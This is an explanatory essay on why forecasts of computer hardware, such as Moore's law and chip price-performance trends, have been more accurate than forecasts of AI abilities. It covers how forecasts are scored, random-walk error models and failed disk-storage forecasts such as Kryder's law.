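# Why forecasts of computer hardware have been more accurate than forecasts of AI abilities

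## What is being compared, and how a forecast is scored

Some forecasts about computing concern hardware, such as how many components a chip will hold or how much calculation a dollar will buy. Others concern what programs running on that hardware will be able to do. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that a single chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. This required ten yearly doublings, and Moore recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) that the industry managed nine, so his forecast was off by about a year. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, as quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). IBM's Deep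 Blue did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Because a count of components and a chess title share no unit, comparing the two records properly requires some vocabulary and a common scale.

The central quantity in hardware forecasts is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. (FLOPS usually means FLOP per second.) Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys, measured either as calculations per second for each dollar spent on a chip or as total calculations for each dollar spent on computing. Forecasters can define such quantities precisely. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* includes a 2022 tournament question about the lowest price, in 2021 dollars,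 of one billion FLOPS on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

AI abilities have no natural unit, so researchers score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. Researchers can instead use a capability milestone, a specific thing that an AI system can or cannot yet do, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion used such a milestone.

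### Levels, dates and probabilities

Moore forecast a level, the value of some quantity in a stated year. The score for a level is the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, about one half in Moore's case, or preferably the logarithm of that ratio. Ratios suit quantities that grow by multiplication, where subtraction can badly mislead. For example, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median forecast of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the true figure as 0.01 million tonnes. The difference of 0.31 million tonnes is tiny compared with the world's emissions, but the ratio is 1 to 32. Its base-2 logarithm is −5, meaning that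 the outcome fell five doublings short of the forecast. Logarithms also treat a forecast twice too high and a forecast twice too low as errors of equal size and opposite sign.

Simon forecast a date, so his score is the signed error in years, the forecast date minus the actual one. His error is 1967 − 1997 = −30, and a negative error means the forecaster expected the event too soon. The average of signed errors shows whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, but it can hide large errors, since −20 and +20 average to zero, so we also need the typical size of the errors. If the forecast date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, we know only the minimum size of the error, and excluding such forecasts as unresolved removes some of the worst misses.

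A forecast can also give the probability that an event will happen by some date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its domain experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On this question the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both very bad. But one event cannot refute either forecast, because events with a 2.3% chance still happen about one time in 43.

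A fair test therefore needs many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if about a tenth of the events they give a 10% chance occur, and about four in five of their 80% intervals contain the outcome. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1970 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would arrive in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. No such machine had arrived by the end of that range in 2004. Whether this counts against Good's calibration depends on how confident he was in the range, and he gave no probability, at least in the passage Muehlhauser quotes.

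*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applied a finer version of the same check to a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each quantity, so Prieto could record the percentile at which the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, those percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread across all the resolved questions, but pooling them hid two errors. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on compute. When forecasts were too bullish, they were often far too bullish. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although the second range should contain four times as many outcomes.

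### From an error in level to an error in years

An error in level, divided by the growth rate, is an error in years. For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace the rule is:

error in years = log₂(outcome ÷ forecast) × doubling time

If a quantity doubles every two years and comes in at half the forecast level, the logarithm is −1 and the error is −2 years. The forecast was two years early, because the quantity needs another two years to reach the forecast level. If the outcome had been double the forecast, the quantity would have passed that level two years ahead of time, and the forecast would have been two years late. For a price, which falls as a technology improves, the ratio is inverted.

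Moore's missing doubling amounts to an error of about one year at the old pace of a doubling a year, or two years if the pace had slowed by then, as Moore (1975) expected it to by the end of the decade in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The conversion uses the rate that held around the date in question, regardless of what the forecaster assumed. Errors in years can also be converted into doublings. For a quantity that doubles every two years, thirty years is fifteen doublings, or a factor of about 33,000, and a hardware forecaster would have to miss by that much to do as badly as Simon.

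Scoring errors in years favors hardware forecasts, because when a quantity grows fast, even a large error in its level amounts to a small error in years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. But population was then growing by only about 1.3% a year, so it took roughly two and a half more years to reach the forecast figure. This forecast was far more accurate than Moore's in level, but less accurate in years.

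Benchmark scores fit the rule badly because they have a ceiling. If someone forecasts 90% and the best system gets 95%, the ratio is 1.06 when counted in right answers but 2 when counted in wrong answers (10% against 5%). Near saturation, a few points may represent a month of progress or several years of it, so it is safer to ask when the score passed the forecast level. Probabilities are easier to convert, provided that the forecaster gives them for a series of dates, because the year in which they pass 50% can serve as the forecast date.

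### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Moore's and Simon's forecasts are convenient to compare, but they are a poor sample because people remember Moore's, which gave rise to Moore's law, for holding and Simon's for failing. Comparing the two would show a gap between hardware and AI even if forecasts in the two fields had been equally accurate overall. Muehlhauser found the same habit in arguments about long-range forecasting in general, where believers list a few old predictions that look prescient and doubters list a few that failed badly.

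Famous forecasts may also have been misquoted or taken out of context. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser points out that the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon's best-known line, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, comes from a passage that goes on to list the jobs in which people would keep their advantage. Cautious remarks from the same years get much less attention. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that the period in which people and computers would think in partnership, before machines could do much of the thinking alone, might last 10 years or 500. Collecting published AI forecasts in bulk does not help much either,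 because about 70% of the collection that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012.

Forecasts should be scored from a list chosen without regard to their outcomes. The software engineer Dan Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough. None scored above 10%. Luu then compared them with people who had better records, but chose those people from memory and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) relied on a firm, Arb Research, that gathered 475 files of nonfiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, about a third of what they wrote, and extracted every prediction it could find. Surveys that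 ask AI experts about a set of milestones, such as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), avoid selecting forecasts by outcome because the list is made before anyone knows the outcomes.

The wording must also be clear enough to judge. In Muehlhauser's examples, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to mark right or wrong, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague to grade. It is unclear whether a chess program would qualify, or a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade if the records are poor. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, researchers had to do some guesswork because neither of their two sources gave a figure for exactly that year.

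Hardware forecasts usually come with a year and a metric, while older AI forecasts often have neither. A friendly grader can round a vague prediction up and a hostile one can round it down, so part of the apparent gap in accuracy may come from the grading. The AI forecasts most useful for the comparison are those that include a number or a testable event. A strict grader could object even to Moore's article. Its subheading says that economics "may dictate" 65,000 components, and Luu declines to score anything that "may" happen, because nothing could prove it false. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that the projection came true, whereas Moore later counted nine doublings instead of the projected ten. That is a difference of a factor of two, much smaller than the disagreements over how to grade AI forecasts.

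The record of the futurist Ray Kurzweil shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on the judge. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate, based on a count of 115 out of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support and judged 4 of the 59 predictions that could fairly be rated to be correct, or 7%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had a panel rate a different batch, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. Armstrong put the share that came true at around 30%, and the panel found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide. For a later batch of 105 predictions about 2019, Karnofsky and Luu got different results from the same ratings. Karnofsky added up all the individual votes and took 12% to be true, while Luu averaged the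 votes on each prediction and found 3 that came out as "true".

Much of this disagreement comes from judging dated predictions as simply right or wrong. If they are scored by signed error, the predicted year minus the actual year, a prediction that came true two years late scores −2, and nobody has to decide whether it was "essentially correct". *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which 38 to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more. This suggests that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, but success rates don't distinguish a forecast that was a year late from one that was thirty years late.

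A forecaster can get a good record by predicting only what is nearly certain, so a score also needs a baseline for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. When a quantity has a long history, researchers can test such a rule without old forecasts by using a hindcast, in which they give the rule only the data up to a past date and score it on what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this with data on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, so nobody had to remember the predictions or interpret their wording. Researchers can't test forecasts of a capability milestone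 this way, because a machine reaches it for the first time only once and there is no series of past data.

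## How hardware trends are extrapolated, and why this has worked

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster works out how fast a quantity has been growing and assumes it will keep growing at that rate. Hardware quantities tend to grow by a constant factor each year, so their logarithms form a straight line when plotted against time. For his 1965 forecast, Moore drew such a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum, and extended it to 1975.

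### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's line showed the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to make. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also makes defects more likely, and past some point the losses from faulty chips outweigh the saving. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. He saw no reason for the yearly doubling to stop within ten years, though he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

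Moore also checked whether such a chip was physically possible. The manufacturing precision of 1965 already allowed 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch or more across. He argued that better engineering could reduce defects without fundamental research, and that a flat chip has enough surface to shed its heat.

Moore's 1965 forecast was within a factor of two, even though his reasoning had left out one of the main sources of growth. In 1975 he broke down the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip that yearly doubling since 1959 implied. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines, down from about 25 micrometers to 5, had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these gave a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what Moore called circuit and device cleverness,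 such as wasting less of the chip on the gaps between components. Flamm (2021) points out in *Measuring Moore's Law* that in 1965 Moore had not anticipated the rapid advances in making features smaller.

The breakdown also gave Moore a reason to change the forecast. He saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines, but the newest memory chips had little wasted space left, so cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without that source of growth, he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since larger chips and finer lines together contributed a factor of 640 over 16 years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

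The revised forecast has held up very well. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) fits two exponential curves to leading Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the first phase and every 25 months in the second. A forecaster who assumed a 24-month doubling would have been less than two years early after forty years of the second phase. Our World in Data also shows a doubling about every two years, over more than half a century of data starting in 1970.

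### A random walk with drift

Moore gave no range around either forecast. Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide such a range should be. They take the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost, y, and assume that it changes from year to year as follows:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The noise, n(t), is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. In the basic model, each year's shock is independent of the others.

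Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and its shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage raises costs by 10% this year, the cost forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. Forecasters more often fit a straight line through all the past points and treat each deviation from it as temporary. This makes distant forecasts look more certain than they are, because it ignores how shocks accumulate.

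To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost, take the average yearly change over the past m years, and continue it for τ more years. The number τ is the forecast's horizon. If K is known, the error in the logarithm of cost follows this rule:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. Over τ years there will be τ of them, each with a variance of K², and the variances add up. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend, which is an average of m noisy past changes and so has a variance of K²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ, and the squared error by τ². In practice K also has to be estimated from the same m changes. Relative to the estimated K², the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only when the record is short.

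The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as many years ahead as the data goes back. Moore had about five years of data and looked ten years ahead, so the first term was 10 and the second was 20. If component counts were about as noisy as transistor costs later were, the basic formula gives a typical error of nearly a factor of 4, so Moore's actual error, a factor of 2, was somewhat smaller than he could have expected.

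Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasting method on past data for 53 technologies, including transistors, computer memory, polyvinyl chloride, milk and beer. From each possible starting year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast's error by the noise in that technology's data so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

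The pooled errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that carry over, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Their model matched the errors at almost every horizon when 63% of each shock also entered the next year's change. However, they chose 63% because it fit best, and the carry-over they estimated directly from the individual technologies averaged only about 25%, so some of the excess may have another cause. Forecasts based on longer records were also more accurate, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, as one would expect if each technology's rate of progress stays fairly constant.

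For example, Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data on the cost of transistors, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. This drift means that the cost falls by 39% a year and halves every 1.4 years, so the forecast for ten years ahead is 1/148 of today's cost. With τ = 10 and m = 37, the sum in the brackets is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and the correction for estimating K raises it to 13.4. Multiplying by K² and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.88 in the natural logarithm of the cost. This is a factor of 2.4, or 1.8 years of decline at the trend rate. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises the typical error to a factor of 3.3, or 2.4 years.

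The table repeats the calculation, with carry-over, for DRAM (the main working memory of computers) and solar panels, using the values that Farmer and Lafond fitted to each technology's full record.

| Technology | Drift (μ) | Noise (K) | Yearly changes (m) | Typical ten-year error, as a factor | Typical ten-year error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
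| Memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 2.1 | 7.5 |

A ten-year forecast for solar panels should come closer to the true cost than one for transistors, but its error in predicting when a given cost will be reached should be three times as many years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, but less than proportionally. By their fit, a technology that improves ten times as fast is only about five times as noisy, so its errors in years are about half as large. Transistors were steadier than even this pattern suggests. At their rate of improvement, the two curves Farmer and Lafond fitted across all the technologies predict a noise level, K, of about 0.3 or 0.4, compared with the actual 0.24.

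### Cost and cumulative production

Moore's law relates progress to time. In a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, Theodore Wright related it to experience instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. In the same notation:

change in y = ω × change in x + noise

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω, a negative number, sets how strongly cost responds to it.

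The two laws give the same forecast when production grows steadily. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by about 10.6% a year, and a forecaster who looked only at how the cost changed over time would find the same rate. The laws diverge if production growth changes. If cumulative production slowed to doubling every four years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 5.4% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10.6%.

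*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) ran hindcasts of Wright's law on 51 products and technologies and found that it tends to perform about as well as Moore's law. For most of the products, cumulative production had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so the data could hardly distinguish the two laws. The hindcasts also favored Wright's law somewhat, because they used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

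Even a close fit to Wright's law would not show that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues note that lower prices usually lead people to buy more, so falling costs may instead cause production to rise. They also cite research on fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. They consider Moore's law just as good, and more convenient, for predicting costs in a given year when no great change in investment is expected. Wright's law is useful for policy questions, such as how subsidizing production would affect prices, but only if experience does lower costs.

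### Why progress has been so regular

Neither law explains why progress should be steady. It may be steady partly because chips improve through many separate advances, in lenses, light sources, chemicals, wafers, transistor designs and circuit layouts. If these are independent, a bad year for one will often coincide with a good year for another. With a hundred equal and independent contributions, the total varies only a tenth as much, in percentage terms, as each contribution does. A genomics paper, *The real cost of sequencing*, similarly explains long exponential trends as many overlapping S-curves, each tracing one innovation that improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

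Chipmakers have often replaced one technique with another. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, a blog post on the history of miniaturization, describes how engineers reached the limit of flat transistors and began building them as upright fins in 2012. By 2020, they had also reached the limit of printing circuits with 193-nanometer ultraviolet light, and the newest process used 13.5-nanometer light.

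However, progress has been much less smooth from year to year than this explanation suggests. Burg and Ausubel found six waves of growth in transistors per square millimeter, a measure that leaves out the effect of larger chips. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely grew for at least three. Their series contains only the densest chip each year from two related companies, which probably makes the steps look sharper than they were across the industry. But the hindcasts also suggest that good and bad years come in runs. Averaging over many improvements seems to work for forecasts of a decade or more, but less well for forecasts of the next year or two.

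Hardware forecasters also have a continuous measure that keeps its meaning. A transistor counted in 1975 is comparable to one counted in 2015, and partial progress shows up as a higher count, so forecasters can notice early that a trend is slowing. Farmer and Lafond describe finding constant units as a problem throughout technology forecasting, since a television from one decade is a very different product from a television of the next, and they expect that better units would make their forecasts more accurate. But the method can work without a perfect unit, since their hindcasts included black-and-white televisions and American cars, and leaving out randomly chosen halves of the technologies made little difference to how the errors grew.

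The measures used for chips have also changed more than the phrase "Moore's law" suggests, and extrapolation worked for people who kept to one measure and its own growth rate. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people extended the law far beyond its original assumptions, from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. According to Flamm (2021), a popular version with an 18-month doubling came from memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years. Anyone who applied that rate for forty years to the number of transistors on Intel's chips, which doubled every 25 months, would have predicted a number nearly 180 times too high. At the actual rate, Intel's chips would have needed more than 15 additional years to reach it.

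### Roadmaps and demand

The semiconductor industry worked to make Moore's forecast come true. In 1987 the US government decided to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, after a defense advisory board warned that they were rapidly losing ground. From 1992, SEMATECH tried to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two (Flamm, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, 2009). Chip makers and their suppliers drew up roadmaps that listed the technologies each new generation would need, when they had to be ready and the problems most likely to delay them. Hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on the American roadmap, which covered the next 15 years (National Research Council, *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors*, 2004). By the end of the 1990s it had become international.

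A new generation of chips needs new lenses, materials and machines at the same time, and a supplier gains little by being ready years before the others. If everyone expects the next generation on the same date, each supplier has good reason to aim for that date, which helps make the forecast come true. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason. The evidence for this effect is fairly good for the years after the roadmaps began. In the mid-1990s, new generations started to arrive every two years, and Flamm (2021) concludes that coordination apparently sustained this faster pace for more than a decade.

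Roadmaps cannot be the whole explanation, though. Transistor counts had grown steadily for about three decades before the first official roadmap in 1994, although chip makers may have used Moore's law as an informal schedule then. That roadmap still assumed about three years between generations, but the next generation, with 250-nanometer features, arrived a year early. Flamm (2009) cites growing global competition as another reason for the faster pace. Companies repeatedly called for a slower cycle to improve their profits, but none could safely slow down when its rivals might not.

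Some shared plans also failed. In 2005 Intel expected the industry to move to wafers 450 millimeters across by the time features reached 22 nanometers. Intel reached 22 nanometers in 2012, but nobody had introduced the larger wafers by 2020. Farmer and Lafond's method also worked on milk and polyvinyl chloride, whose makers had no comparable roadmap. Coordination probably helped set the pace of chip progress and keep it on schedule, but a trend can be predictable without it.

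Customers were also willing to pay for each generation because it made transistors cheaper, as the arithmetic in Flamm (2021) shows. Each generation made the smallest features about 30% narrower, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers. The cost of a transistor therefore halved with each generation, falling 21% a year on a three-year cycle and almost 30% a year on a two-year cycle. Computer makers, the industry's largest customers, bought more chips as prices fell, and cheaper computers reduced the cost of designing and modeling the next generation. The industry needed this growing market because the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law.

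But high demand does not guarantee progress. The world has bought enormous amounts of coal for 150 years, yet Farmer and Lafond find no long-term trend in its price after inflation. Demand for computing has grown exponentially with the rise of AI, but transistors have been shrinking more slowly than before. Demand can fund improvements when engineers still have room to make them. Chip designers had that room for fifty years, and Moore had good physical arguments in 1965 and 1975 for expecting that they would.

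### Trends that nobody collected

Selective memory affects trends as well as famous forecasts. A trend that stopped holding after five years probably never got a name, and perhaps nobody kept its data. In 1964, a year before Moore's article, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted how many logic gates the industry would produce a decade later. According to Burg and Ausubel, his prediction was much too low.

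The objection also applies to the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly by whether data were available, and people are more likely to publish a long price series for a product that succeeded. They then dropped the 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond also reran the test on random halves of the remaining 53, which shows that no small group of technologies drives the result but not how the missing technologies would have affected it.

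The size of this bias is hard to estimate. The model does not assume that costs always fall, so it would give a technology that never improved a drift near zero and might forecast it well. Technologies that improve quickly for a decade and then stop are harder to forecast. Disk density and processor clock speed both slowed sharply after long periods of rapid growth, and a collection with more such cases would show larger errors at long horizons. Even in the selected data, progress more than 11 years ahead was somewhat slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this well. The error ranges in the table are therefore probably too narrow for a technology chosen today for its recent fast improvement.

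The objection applies less to Moore's 1975 forecast than to his 1965 one. In 1975 he was revising a forecast he had published ten years earlier, about a quantity he had chosen before anyone knew how it would change. But this is still one forecast about one technology, so its success cannot show how often similar forecasts fail.

### Where chip trends stand

Transistor density is growing more slowly than it used to. Soft Machines estimates the smallest possible area of a transistor from the spacing of its parts and finds that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. Progress then slowed slightly, continued for about another decade with the upright transistors, and has slowed markedly since 2020. The slowdown is hard to see from names such as "2 nanometers", which no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip and serve mainly as marketing. Flamm (2021) dates the end of the two-year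 cycle of new generations to 2014.

Buyers of AI chips have still been getting much more for their money. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated that the price-performance of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the annual rise was 36% to 66%. The estimate uses manufacturers' peak performance figures, which real workloads rarely reach. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses what the companies paid to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

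The growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. But a longer comparison gives some support to the average rate. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

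Growth has been slightly slower for one manufacturer over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. GPUs, or graphics processing units, perform many calculations in parallel, and most AI systems run on them. The chips' performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers and 31.3% a year for 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. These figures use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, and Epoch AI's estimate on the same basis is 45%.

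Some of this growth came from changes that manufacturers cannot easily repeat. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit calculations in 2016 and special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Earlier chips had no hardware for 16-bit numbers, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speeds, and the trend line combines 32-bit and 16-bit calculations. The best chips have become slower since 2022 at calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientists often need but AI does not. NVIDIA has also put two pieces of silicon into one Blackwell processor, because single pieces had almost reached the largest size the printing equipment can handle.

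Memory has improved much more slowly. The separate memory that comes with these chips grew by 9.0% a year per dollar, and the speed at which data move between that memory and the processor grew by 7.8%. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data therefore gains far less from a new chip than the main trend suggests. Launch prices have also doubled about every five years, so part of the increase in speed per chip reflects buyers paying more for each one.

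Extending Epoch AI's trend by five years, to the end of 2030, gives 7.3 times as much performance per dollar as at the end of 2025. The increase would be 4.7-fold if the true growth rate is at the bottom of the 90% interval and 12.6-fold if it is at the top. The range is much narrower in years, since chips would reach the forecast level about a year and a half late at the slower rate and about a year early at the faster one. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the past growth rate, which is large because the record covers less than three years. Allowing for new shocks before 2030 would widen them.

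## Hardware forecasts that failed

Forecasters who extrapolated trends in other computer parts have sometimes been wrong by a factor of ten or more. Disk capacity, processor clock speed and memory prices all followed long exponential trends, as transistor counts did, then abruptly stopped following them.

### Disk storage

Kryder's law held that the density of disk drives, the number of bits stored on each square inch of disk, would more than double every two years. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* traces the name to a 2005 *Scientific American* article that interviewed Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) compared disks with newer kinds of memory that might replace them by 2020. They assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about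 40 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40.

Growth of 40% a year for eleven years multiplies density by 1.4¹¹, or about 40, so the projection of about 40 TB in 2020 implies a drive of roughly 1 TB in 2009. At 15% a year, density would have grown only 4.7-fold, and the drive would have held less than 5 TB in 2020. A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the 2020 capacity as more than 14 TB, which was also far too high.

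Density actually grew by about 10% a year, from 744 gigabits per square inch in 2011, according to eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density*, to 1,307 in a Seagate drive of 2017, according to StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* At the 2017 density, two 2.5-inch disks hold about 2 TB, a twentieth of the forecast, and manufacturers released no new 2.5-inch models after 2018. At 10% a year, density would take about 31 years to grow twentyfold. By that measure, Kryder's forecast was about as premature as Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion, which was thirty years too early.

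The past record seemed to support 40%, but it combined very different periods. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in.* puts average growth from 1957 to 2015 at 41% a year, an average that includes about twenty years at 25% and a later surge to 60% after engineers introduced better read heads. If a technology's progress is as noisy as that of transistors, the random-walk model gives a typical error of a little over a factor of 3 for an eleven-year forecast based on such a long record. Kryder's forecast was off by a factor of 20.

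Physical limits slowed progress. A drive stores each bit in a small magnetized patch, and a smaller patch is more likely to flip spontaneously and corrupt the data. Engineers can choose a material that is harder to flip, but writing to it takes a stronger magnetic field, and the materials available for the write head limit that field. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* explains that heat-assisted recording gets around this limit by heating and cooling the bit in less than a billionth of a second, so that a weaker field can change it.

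Kryder knew about this limit and had some reason to think engineers would get past it. In *Seventy Years of Magnetic Disk Drive Technology* (2007), he recalled that ten years earlier the industry had expected the same effect to stop progress at 36 gigabits per square inch. Drives had since passed 130 gigabits, partly because engineers had begun to magnetize bits at right angles to the disk instead of along it. Kryder thought heat-assisted recording and bit-patterned media, in which each bit has its own magnetic island, might increase density another 400 times, and he projected 50 terabits per square inch for about 2026. An industry roadmap that TechSpot reported in 2024 put density at around 2 terabits per square inch in 2025.

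Heat-assisted and bit-patterned hard drives took far longer than drive makers had planned. *Talk at Seagate* (2016), a post on DSHR's Blog, reproduces a 2008 Seagate slide with heat-assisted drives forecast for 2009 and bit-patterned drives for 2013. By 2016 those dates had moved to 2017 and 2021. According to the Computer History Museum, selected customers did not receive heat-assisted drives for testing until 2022. David Rosenthal, the engineer who writes the blog, argues that as a technology nears its physical limits, the cost of turning a laboratory demonstration into a mass product rises exponentially.

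Disk prices also stopped following their old trend. Rosenthal and Preeti Gupta, a doctoral student, found that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at the usual pace from 2010. The slowdown began in 2010, before floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in October 2011. Prices jumped after the floods, but the floods don't account for the whole gap, which was still there two and a half years later. They also don't explain why density grew so slowly, since losing factories reduces the number of drives without changing how many bits fit on a square inch.

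The estimate that disks in 2014 cost seven times as much as on the old trend depends on how steep that trend was. From the same graph, Rosenthal projected that the gap would reach 130 to 300 times by 2020, which requires the old trend to halve costs every year. But according to DSHR's Blog, costs had been falling by 30 to 40% a year. At 40%, a sevenfold gap in 2014 would have grown to between 40 and 80 times by 2020.

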